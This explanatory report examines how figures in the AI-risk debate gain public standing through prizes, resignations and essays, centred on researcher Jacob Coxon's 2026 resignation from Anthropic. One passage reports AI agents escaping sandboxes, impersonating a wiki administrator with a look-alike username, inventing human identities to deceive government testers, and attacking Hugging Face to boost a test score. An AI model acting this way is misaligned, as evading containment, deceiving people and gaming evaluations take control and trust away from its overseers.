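# Public figures in debates about AI risk: how they gain and lose standing, and whether attention changes what they say

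## The people who argue about advanced AI in public, and what gives them standing

A small number of people do most of the public arguing about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They include scientists who built the field, heads of the companies that now lead it, writers who took up the subject long before there was an AI industry, and critics who think talk of human extinction is mistaken or harmful. Few journalists, voters or legislators can check the technical arguments themselves, so they have to decide whom to listen to. The argument about risk has therefore become partly an argument about who gets a hearing.

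Scientific rank is a poor guide to who gets a public hearing. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher almost unknown outside the industry, announced on X that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly. According to the news outlet Zeteo, the thread dominated headlines and cable news within days. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, put the post's views at more than 110 million. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, had been giving much the same warning since he left Google in 2023, and he repeated it on the BBC programme Newsnight the day after Coxon's post. Yet according to Axios, millions of people first learned from that week's uproar that AI researchers discuss the odds of human extinction. Nobody can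 say how many times larger Coxon's audience was, because a view on X means only that a post appeared on a screen, and there is no single count of the audience for Hinton's three years of lectures and broadcasts.

### The main groups of speakers

Hinton is one of several senior scientists who warn about the risks of advanced AI. Others include Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Most of the writers and forecasters hold no academic post. Eliezer Yudkowsky has written about controlling very capable AI since about 2000, Nate Soares runs the institute that grew out of that work, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and now publishes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop.

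The heads of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, both build the technology and warn about it. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk founded xAI. Their dual role makes for interesting news stories. Kennedy (2026) calls Amodei "Doomer Dario" in a Channel 4 News piece, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. "Doomer" is a usually hostile label for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely.

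Two other groups reject the emphasis on extinction, for different reasons. Sceptics doubt that AI will wipe out humanity. They include Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who still favours regulation on other grounds. AI ethics critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and surveillance. The best known are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender.

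*AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay on Schneier on Security that first ran in The New York Times, groups the speakers differently. It divides them into "doomsayers" (Hinton and Bengio), "reformers" (Gebru) and "warriors" (including Altman), who speak of competition and national security. The essay openly sides with the reformers and sorts people partly by their supposed motives, which are themselves in dispute. It also states that Google dismissed Gebru for pointing out the risks of ever-larger language models, though Google said it had accepted her resignation. Sorting by occupation and stated view avoids some of these problems, but the groups overlap. Former lab employees like Coxon and Kokotajlo could belong to more than one, and Musk was a famous outsider to AI before he ran a lab.

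He was an outsider when he helped give the idea its first wide hearing. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and the statistician I. J. Good had all written about machines that might match or outstrip people, and Yudkowsky's institute dates from 2000, but the subject stayed within small circles until 2014. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) describes what happened next. In April 2014 Russell and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, wrote in The Huffington Post that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". In July the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In October Musk guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". The following January Bill Gates agreed with him by name and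 said he did not understand why some people were unconcerned. The arguments came mainly from people the public had never heard of, but they spread through the fame that Hawking, Musk and Gates had earned in cosmology, electric cars and software.

### Standing, and the audiences that grant it

In this report, standing means how far a given audience treats a person as worth hearing on AI risk. The four audiences that matter are fellow researchers, the press, the public and policymakers, and they grant standing in different ways. Researchers cite people, hire them and award them prizes; journalists quote and invite them; members of the public follow them, share what they say and recognise their names; legislators ask them for testimony and briefings. A person who has standing with one audience may not be able to use it to gain standing with another.

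Sociologists of science make a similar distinction. Rödder, Guenther and Joubert (2025), in *They never appear on TV*, treat academic reputation and media prominence as separate forms of capital, which start to compete once a scientist becomes publicly visible. One can rise while the other falls, as happened with four British scientists whose portrayal in the mass media Fahy (2010) studied in *The Celebrity Scientists*: Stephen Hawking, the biologist Richard Dawkins, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and the environmental scientist James Lovelock. All four drew their authority from scientific credentials and their wide appeal from popular books. Their peers criticised them, saying that popular renown had eclipsed their standing inside science.

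It is harder to show that the same has happened to anyone in the AI debate. Hinton clearly has standing with policymakers, since he addressed an AI briefing for senators at the US Capitol on 16 September 2026 (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Among researchers the picture is mixed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) cites Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who in 2024 called the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and named Hinton as one of those making it. Her disagreement is weak evidence that he has lost standing, because people argue with those they think are worth answering. It would be stronger evidence if colleagues stopped replying to him or said that his views on the subject deserve no special weight.

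### Visible scientists

The idea that scientists earn fame and scientific esteem for different things goes back to Rae Goodell, who wrote her Stanford doctoral dissertation on what she called visible scientists and published it as a book in 1977. *Standing in the limelight* (*Physics Today*, 1975) describes her method. In August 1972 she asked 24 people, mostly science news writers, to name the most visible scientists. They named 39, led by the biologists Barry Commoner (19 mentions) and Paul Ehrlich (14). She also conducted 95 interviews over some five years. Because journalists chose the names, the list measures standing with the press and is little direct evidence of standing with the public.

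Goodell, quoted in *The types of visible scientists* (Olesk, 2021), wrote that these people owed their visibility to "activities in the tumultuous world of politics and controversy", rather than to discoveries, popular teaching or leadership of the profession. She listed five traits: a visible scientist is relevant to some public concern, controversial, articulate, colourful, and reputable as a scientist. Colleagues award only the last, while the other four suit the needs of newspapers and television. Olesk also cites Fahy's later observation that the scientists partly shaped their public image to fit those traits, so that the media would be more likely to choose them.

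According to *Physics Today*, visible scientists risked ostracism by their colleagues for leaving the laboratory, speaking outside their field, or taking results to the public before referees had seen them. In 1960, the journal *Physical Review Letters* announced that it would reject any paper whose substance had already appeared in newspapers. Goodell thought that refereeing protected quality and that a press dominated by a few scientists would distort the issues. She proposed that more scientists speak publicly and that they make clear whether they were speaking as scientific authorities or as concerned citizens.

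Researchers have not settled how much an expert's reputation still matters to journalists. Leidecker-Sandmann, Promies and Lehmkuhl (2025), in *Female expertise in public discourses*, review earlier studies and call the findings inconsistent. Some recent work on German news suggests that journalists, especially on specialised science desks, are more likely to pick scientists with strong publication records, but older research and another recent study do not confirm the link. Journalists may also value experts for their previous media experience, communication skills, strong opinions and availability.

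The public seems to value scientific reputation in visible scientists. In February 2023, Rödder and colleagues asked 1,000 people in Germany and 1,000 in South Africa what such scientists should be like. On a five-point scale, South Africans rated a good scientific reputation highest, at 4.56, while Germans rated clear speech highest, at 4.14, followed closely by reputation at 4.01. Being controversial scored only a little above 3 in both countries. But even after three years of a pandemic that had regularly put virologists on television, most respondents did not name a single living visible scientist in their own country, so people may value reputation highly without knowing much about who has it.

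Like most of Goodell's subjects, Hinton established himself in science before he spoke out on policy. Coxon spoke out first, with an important topic and an accusation that was bound to cause controversy, but hardly any scientific reputation that the public could have known about. But he had spent three years inside the two companies he accused, and within hours or days people who still worked there agreed with him. Axios judged that the warning became far more explosive once Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (the group that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend), backed it in public. Goodell's list does not include inside knowledge, which is a gap when it is applied to AI.

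### What a p(doom) figure means

Hubinger also gave a number of the kind known as p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These estimates have become the most quoted contributions to the debate. People who give them are often estimating different things, although the notation suggests a single quantity. The figures below come from Axios, Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), and 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview Hinton gave to The Guardian in autumn 2026.

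| Speaker | Figure | Event | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | the next few decades |
| Hubinger | over 10% | human extinction | the next decade |
| Musk | up to 20% | unclear | unclear |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | unclear |
| Paul Christiano, former head of alignment at OpenAI | "meaningful risk", no number | catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | the very near term |

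Things could go really badly without humans going extinct, so one person could consistently put the chance of things going really badly at 25% and the chance of extinction at 5%. Amodei's figure therefore doesn't show that he is gloomier than Hinton. Swoboda and colleagues found that people on both sides of the debate use terms just as loosely. Bengio has used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and the critic Aidan Gomez has done the same with "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". Philosophers normally use "existential" to cover extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or a dystopia without escape. Swoboda and colleagues propose keeping the word for extinction, since most of the discussion is about that.

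The time span matters just as much. If we assume, crudely, that the risk is the same in every decade, a probability *p* per decade grows to 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ over *n* decades. Hubinger's 10% would then come to about 27% over thirty years, while Hinton's 10–20% over thirty years is only about 3.5–7% per decade. The two estimates sound alike, but per decade they differ by a factor of between one and a half and three. The risk is surely not the same in every decade, and Hinton doesn't believe it is. He said on Newsnight that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less.

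People also repeat some statements without their conditions. Axios quotes Christiano as expecting a permanent loss of control *if* someone builds superintelligence without better alignment methods, after which "most people could die". Converting that to a p(doom) would require his estimate of how likely anyone is to do so, and a view on whether "most people" is close enough to everyone. Outlets also attribute the same figure to different people. 凤凰网's report on the Newsnight interview, *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), attributes the "over 10%" to Coxon, while Axios attributes it to Hubinger.

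None of these numbers comes from a model with a record of accurate predictions. Hinton told Newsnight that 10% seemed a not unreasonable guess, that 1% would be silly, and that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Axios explains that people inside a lab can take "10%" as that kind of guess, shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. People outside hear a safety warning and compare it with the risk they would accept from an aircraft or a drug.

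Hinton intends it to be heard that way. In the Guardian interview, as 凤凰网 relays it, he said he was not predicting anything but wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of rolling over. He was replying to Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had objected that the figure rests on neither science nor research and that coming from a scientist doesn't make it scientific. Huang has an obvious interest, since he sells the hardware on which the labs train their models, but his complaint is close to the one behind Goodell's remedy. People who hear 10% from a Nobel laureate may well take it for a finding, although Hinton offers it as a judgement.

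Hubinger had the opposite problem. His position at Anthropic gave the number weight, but it also raised the question of what he had been doing there. When he said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, Zeteo retorted that making such a plan was presumably his job.

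## Scientific prizes and resignations as sources of authority

Hinton and Hubinger gave much the same figure for the risk from AI, and most listeners judged it by who was speaking. They could take a prize as evidence of the speaker's achievement. They could also take a resignation as evidence of conviction, because the speaker had given something up in order to speak, but neither a prize nor a resignation is direct evidence about the danger.

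### What the laureates' prizes certify

The Association for Computing Machinery gives the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun kept working on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many numerical weights, through years when most of the field considered them a dead end. On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield the Nobel Prize in Physics for "foundational discoveries and inventions" that enable machine learning with such networks.

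Both committees judged finished work and did not assess their winners' forecasts. They decided that the ideas were original and had turned out to matter a great deal. Hinton's Nobel was mostly for the Boltzmann machine, a type of network he helped develop in the 1980s.

The prizes are still somewhat relevant, because part of Hinton's case for worry is about how neural networks learn, and few people know more about that. A participant in *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?*, an online discussion that began when the Academy announced the prize ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), summarised his reasoning. Many identical copies of a digital system can train in parallel on different data and then exchange their changed weights. Brains can't do that, and they probably also learn by a less efficient method. But whether such systems could escape human control also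 depends on what goals future systems will have, on safety methods that nobody has finished, and on how companies and governments behave. Hinton's work on the Boltzmann machine doesn't give him special insight into those questions.

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for the same body of work, rejects the idea that AI threatens humanity. He called it "preposterously ridiculous" to the BBC in June 2023 and "complete B.S." to The Wall Street Journal days after Hinton's Nobel Prize. The work that won them the Turing Award does not show which of them is right. LeCun thinks that today's language models lack any real grasp of the physical world or ability to plan, that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers will build in safe objectives much as they made airliners safe. Hinton expects capable systems to seek more control, because control helps with almost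 any goal.

The split among the laureates weakens appeals to their authority, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose that a laureate's verdict on whether advanced AI threatens humanity is right 70% of the time, that the three reach their verdicts independently, and that a listener starts out undecided. Hinton's warning alone should bring the listener's estimate of the chance that AI is a threat to 70%. Bengio's agreement raises it to about 84%, and LeCun's dissent returns it to 70%, the same as after hearing Hinton alone. Someone who quotes only Hinton or only LeCun determines which way the listener leans. The 70% accuracy rate is invented, and Hinton and Bengio have known each other for decades, so their agreement counts for less than the calculation assumes.

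Most people in the online discussion were already worried about AI, and few treated Hinton's Nobel Prize as evidence of danger. The person who started the discussion had barely changed their view in response to either Hinton or LeCun, and guessed that people cited Hinton because he helped to persuade the public and the powerful. Another participant said Hinton's concern is evidence that worrying "isn't silly", rather than evidence that it is correct. He understands the technology and has no obvious stake in frightening people, which makes it hard to dismiss all such worry as ignorance or salesmanship. LeCun's dissent doesn't undermine this modest claim, since a view can be respectable even if another laureate rejects it.

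The Nobel Prize mainly changed Hinton's audience. Researchers already knew about his Turing Award, but most of the public had never heard of it, while the Nobel Prize is widely known. His arguments did not change when the prize was announced on 8 October 2024. He used the new attention immediately. According to a participant in the discussion, AI risk was the only real topic of his first telephone interview after the announcement.

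### Why leaving a job makes a warning more credible

Someone who leaves a well-paid job over worries about AI is harder to suspect of insincerity than a company head who voices the same worries but keeps building it. The economist Michael Spence explained the general principle in 1973. A sacrifice meant to signal some quality is informative when people who lack that quality would not find the sacrifice worthwhile.

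A sincere employee who resigns publicly gains both the benefits of publicity (fame, job offers, perhaps a book) and relief at no longer doing the work. A pretender gains only the benefits of publicity. Each will leave if the gains outweigh everything they give up by leaving. A resignation therefore helps the audience tell the two apart only when the employee gives up more than the publicity is worth, but less than the publicity and the relief are worth together. If the publicity alone is worth more than what they give up, both will leave and the audience learns nothing about sincerity.

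Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 comes close to the ideal case. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that he put at about 85% of his family's net worth. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI dropped the condition and let former staff keep their shares, but he could not have known this when he refused.

Even a sacrifice on that scale is evidence only of his sincerity, and sincere people can be wrong. A lab with thousands of employees will usually have a few who are alarmed enough to leave, whatever the actual danger. His departure is also weak evidence of what his colleagues thought, since people who stay may be worried too. Coxon told TIME, in an interview The Bhutanese also ran as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that he had talked to "many" colleagues before he left and found broad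 agreement that the industry's course carried significant risks. He said they stayed out of something like fatalism, taking the race as given and trying to make their own part of it as safe as they could.

### Four departures compared

The best-known public departures have little in common except their general subject. The view counts below come from the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

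| Person | Date | Post | Message | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | May 2023 | senior researcher, Google | AI may become dangerous sooner than he had thought | interview in The New York Times; no comparable count |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | co-head of OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence | OpenAI had put products ahead of safety | 6.1 million views on X |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | safeguards team, Anthropic | "the world is in peril" | about 1 million views in 48 hours |
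| Jacob Coxon | 8 September 2026 | pretraining researcher, Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic are "gambling with our lives" | over 100 million views within days |

Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the accusations differ. Leike wrote about one company's priorities, which he had seen from a senior position, and complained that his own team had struggled to get computing power. Coxon accused two companies of taking part in a race that neither should be running. Hinton accused nobody and did not leave in protest. On the day his interview appeared, he wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, and that Google had "acted very responsibly". His departure removed a conflict of interest, which is a good reason to listen to him.

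Hinton, Leike and Sharma also gave up different amounts by resigning. Hinton was 75 and near retirement anyway. Leike joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, within two weeks. Sharma left the industry and said he would study poetry, and people on X made fun of him for it. PC Gamer called his letter "vagueposting" and quoted one user who had never before seen a resignation letter with "main character energy (and footnotes)". Another user remarked that the AI safety resignation letter was now a literary genre, with enough examples to fill a book.

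These four cases offer little sign that the public keeps track of what people give up when they resign. Sharma gave up more than Leike but reached about a sixth as many people. Leike's specific accusation against a famous company probably drew more attention than Sharma's poetry. What a speaker gave up matters more to the smaller number of people who ask whether the speaker is sincere.

### Coxon's resignation, step by step

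Coxon studied mathematics at Cambridge and joined OpenAI in 2023, where he worked on models including GPT-4o. Most researchers who had left frontier labs with public warnings had worked on safety, but Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a new model learns from vast amounts of data, so he had helped to build the abilities he now feared. When TIME asked whether he regretted it, he said "Definitely".

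He moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to a Wall Street Journal interview that To Vima also carried. He said he had found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest, but had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across a range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the industry slowed down together. He thought that by the end of 2027 things "could be out of control already".

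Coxon had posted nothing when the Journal published its article on Tuesday 8 September 2026. His thread of seven posts followed 18 minutes later, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. He must therefore have given the newspaper the story in advance on an agreed timetable, as people who leave with a message ordinarily do. In one post he said that the remedy might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on them, but never fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

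Others at Anthropic besides Hubinger endorsed Coxon's account. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on supervising models too capable for people to check directly. Marks wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

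By the evening of Wednesday 9 September the post had more than 90 million views. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* notes that it had frightened the singer Sheryl Crow, among others. That day Wikipedia's volunteers created an article about Coxon, which their rules allow only for people with significant coverage in independent, reliable sources. Coxon gave interviews to Axios, TIME and Wired that week, and television covered the story. On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", although the proposal Amodei had published the day before was to pace development without halting training. Nearly a month after the resignation, IBTimes UK's *Jon Stewart Mocks Trump Strategy on AI Self-Regulation* (2026) still put Coxon's warning in a headline, next to a segment of The Daily Show.

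Some of the coverage was hostile. In a post on 24 September, the online publication Pirate Wires cited unnamed sources who said that DEY., a PR firm with many prominent AI safety advocates as clients, was booking Jacob Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he was working with no third party. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the post to the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

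### How much Coxon knew and how much he gave up

Critics also seized on how briefly he had worked at Anthropic. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been there for four months. paddo relays a Daily Caller report that he joined in July, and mentions critics who say he lasted six weeks. These accounts can't all be right, since a July start would mean he stayed ten weeks at most. In his opening post, he described three years of research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", which is true on any of these dates but could suggest a long career at Anthropic, when he had spent nearly all of that time at OpenAI.

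His short stay matters most for his claims about Anthropic, which are limited. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race will "cut corners". So when he says that Anthropic is not acting responsibly, he is judging its decision to race at all, which an outsider could also do from public information. He could, however, describe the mood inside at first hand. He said that people at Anthropic debated the risks openly, while OpenAI was more guarded, partly because it leaked more, and had more staff who were there for the money or had not thought about the stakes.

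He also told Axios that Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares outright. He left two months short of that, and said that he now had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. Anthropic was preparing one of the largest share sales ever, and he could easily have waited two more months, so his leaving when he did is fair evidence of sincerity. He still has a financial interest in AI, though, because he holds shares in OpenAI. Critics who think that warnings of doom make AI companies look more valuable can point to those shares, while anyone who expects the warnings to bring regulation and lower profits would see a further sacrifice.

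Coxon also benefited from the publicity. Gizmodo observed that he would now have more choices than the week before, and he told Wired that he might take up independent commentary or work for an auditor or regulator. But his sincerity should be judged by what he could expect when he resigned. Leike had drawn 6 million views and Sharma 1 million, with a good deal of ridicule. Coxon had arranged for a national newspaper to carry his story, so he expected some attention, but nobody could have planned on 100 million views.

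The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raises a different objection in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" but says that Coxon held it before joining either company. He describes Coxon as a member of an organised network in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI, and says that the network helped to orchestrate his exit. Coxon told TIME that the world had looked very different three years earlier, and that it took him time to "fully internalize emotionally" that things might well go wrong. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a person can hold a belief for years before acting on it. If Goertzel is right about the early belief, the resignation is still sincere, but it is weaker evidence that something inside the labs would alarm a neutral observer.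 Coxon says that no single breakthrough made him resign.

### Why this warning reached so many more people

Coxon told Wired that his reach was "basically a question of timing", and pointed to a run of security incidents. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counts three major cases in which AI agents escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and did things nobody had authorised. In the case that came to light only days before the resignation, OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. They imitated its administrator by registering the same username with one letter replaced by a near-identical Cyrillic one. In another, agents invented human identities to deceive people during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Coxon cited an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI models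 carried out to improve their score on a cybersecurity test.

Timing must have helped Coxon, but other people spoke up at almost the same time with less effect. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed an open letter after two OpenAI models escaped. Two days before Coxon's thread, Pachocki wrote a blog post calling for "extreme caution" and a coordinated slowdown. He was far more senior than Coxon and wrote amid the same news. So the incidents may have made it possible for a warning to get wide attention without determining whose would. It may have helped that Coxon had quit, which a reporter could explain in one sentence.

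Lichtenberg gives more weight to the backlash against data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers and use a lot of electricity. Data centres were not yet a political issue when Hinton left Google. In three separate opinion trackers, the public moved from an even split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, just when Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity bills. Gallup and The Economist/YouGov both found that at least 71% opposed having one nearby.

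People who resent AI companies over electricity prices may well be more receptive to the claim that the companies are reckless. But the evidence is only a coincidence of timing across four resignations, and the polls asked about buildings and bills, not extinction. The theory explains the gap between Leike and Coxon better than the gap between Sharma and Coxon. Opinion hardened between February and September, but Coxon drew at least a hundred times as many views as Sharma, and a modest shift in mood could produce a jump that large only if something else amplified its effect.

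Paddo attributes that multiplier to Coxon's colleagues. He argues that earlier leavers met silence from their former employers, while Coxon's colleagues quickly confirmed what he said, which turned one person's claim into a disclosure. This overstates the contrast with earlier cases. In May 2024 Altman publicly replied to Leike that he was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". But Altman gave no probability of extinction and did not say that OpenAI lacked a plan, as Hubinger did of Anthropic. Hubinger and the others may also have replied partly because the post was already spreading, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Comparing hourly view counts with the times of the replies would help.

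Repost rates also suggest that Coxon's numbers came from how widely X, the press and large accounts spread the post, rather than from unusual enthusiasm in each reader. By 13 September, according to paddo, Coxon's first post had 169 million views and 164,000 reposts, or about one repost for every thousand views. Sharma's letter had about 5,000 reposts for a million views, or one for every 200, so Sharma's readers were about five times as likely to pass it on. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and a post that spreads beyond its natural audience always reaches more indifferent readers.

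Goertzel and others suspect an organised push. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, argues that no fake grassroots campaign can produce over 100 million views in a day, and that if one could, the AI industry would have a much better image. That is a good argument against a campaign having manufactured the whole response, but it does not rule out a small push at the start, which can sometimes matter a great deal. Sceptics noticed that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes.

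### Cascades, and what colleagues can add

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it, which makes it more plausible to others. This works equally well for true and false claims. As Lichtenberg says, the size of Coxon's audience is therefore no reason to believe him more than Sharma or Hinton.

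In an information cascade, people reason correctly from what they see others do, but the group still learns almost nothing. Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each person has a private signal about it, from their own reading or experience, that is right 70% of the time. Two people receive the signal "true" and publicly endorse the claim. Each signal multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 7/3 (0.7/0.3), so together they raise the odds from 1:1 to 49:9, a probability of about 84%.

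A third person has seen both endorsements, but their own signal is "false". That signal multiplies the odds by 3/7, lowering them to 7 to 3. The third person still thinks the claim is 70% likely to be true, so they endorse it too.

The fourth person knows that the third would have joined whichever signal they received, and so learns nothing from that endorsement. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also joins regardless of their own signal, as does everyone after them. However many supporters there are, their endorsements reflect the evidence of only the first two people. If the claim is false, there is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that those two both receive a mistaken "true" signal, and then everyone after them is wrong too.

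Most of Coxon's 164,000 reposts seem to have come from people like those later in that line. Few of them had any private information about what goes on at Anthropic. Many people also repost something because it is frightening or funny, without endorsing it, so the total is even less informative.

If Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Benton each had an independent signal of the same quality and reported it honestly, the odds would rise to about 30 to 1, or 97%. But their signals are far from independent. Three of them still work for a company that attracts people who worry about AI, and they share its meetings, internal documents and chat channels. If all four drew on exactly the same evidence, their agreement would count as one signal, or 70%. The true figure is somewhere between the two. Disagreement may also have gone unseen, because an Anthropic researcher who thought Coxon was wrong had little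 reason to say so to an audience of 100 million, and no one has published a poll of the staff.

How much weight the four deserve depends on which claim they are supporting. Coxon wrote that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. Hubinger and Marks know firsthand what they and their colleagues believe, so their word is strong evidence of that. Their views on whether AI could kill everyone soon are expert opinions about something that has never happened, and agreement among people in the same building adds much less support. The posts spread the two claims together, so a reader could easily take good evidence for the first as good evidence for the second.

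The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, whom paddo quotes, called the episode a preference cascade, in which people have hidden what they think and each one who speaks makes it safer for the next. Coxon's account fits this description because he wrote that executives soften their words for the press and express fear in private. A preference cascade reveals information that people already had, while an information cascade hides it. "Preference cascade" seems the better description of what happened among Anthropic's staff, but only in part, because Altman and Amodei had signed a public warning about extinction in 2023. "Information cascade" is more accurate for the millions who passed the post on.

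### Leaving, staying and Bengio's call

*Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that Coxon's thread had also asked other employees to rethink their work. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left as well. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) reported that he called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Robinson drew far less attention than Coxon, but he was in some ways the better witness. His job was to tell the public how safe OpenAI's models were, so he could speak about the company's conduct as well as the direction of the industry.

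On 8 October 2026, two years to the day after Hinton's Nobel Prize, the Turing laureate Bengio published the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, using his scientific standing to ask for more resignations. Bengio has never depended on a frontier lab for his living, so he can make the request without hypocrisy, but he is also asking others to make a sacrifice that he does not face.

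Bengio's advice conflicts with the reason Coxon's colleagues gave for staying, which was that they could at least make their own part of the work safer. Staying also let Hubinger support Coxon's account as a current employee. If employees like him take the advice, the next person to resign with a warning will have fewer colleagues left who can confirm it.

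## Essays, op-eds and open letters

Most people who want to warn the public about AI lack the standing that comes from winning a Nobel Prize or resigning from a frontier lab, but they can write about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who never attended university, had written about the subject for two decades, mostly for readers of specialist blogs, when one of his magazine articles came up at a White House press briefing in March 2023.

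What writers gain depends partly on the form they choose. An op-ed is a short opinion article by an outside contributor, who benefits from the publication's authority and needs a demand that others can quote in a sentence. A long self-published essay lacks an editor's endorsement, but it gives the writer room to show command of detail, and officials can pass it to one another. The organisers of an open letter benefit from the combined standing of everyone who signs, and usually gain standing themselves.

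### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

At the end of March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. On 29 March Yudkowsky (2023) explained in TIME why he had not signed, in an essay titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. The magazine's author note described him as "widely regarded as a founder of the field". Few of its readers could have checked that claim, and most had probably never heard of him.

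He thought six months was better than nothing but far too little. Getting from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023 had taken more than 60 years, and he thought making a superhuman system safe could easily take half as long. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he expected the first failure with such a system to leave nobody alive to learn from it. He wrote that the most likely result of building one under current conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

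In TIME, he therefore proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that labs use to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also limit the computing power that anyone could use to train a system, and lower the limit as training methods improved. He might have exempted systems trained only for biology, but would have dropped the exemption if it complicated matters.

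Critics seized on how Yudkowsky wanted to enforce an international agreement against large AI training runs. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, the countries in it should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that they should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

He answered the critics on Twitter. On 30 March he argued that all law ultimately rests on force, and that he had been frank about his plan's drawbacks so that people could argue honestly that they were too great. On 31 March he denied having suggested nuclear strikes. He said he had meant that the allies should destroy such a data centre even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He agreed that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and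 he called his proposal extraordinary. But he noted that Israel had bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

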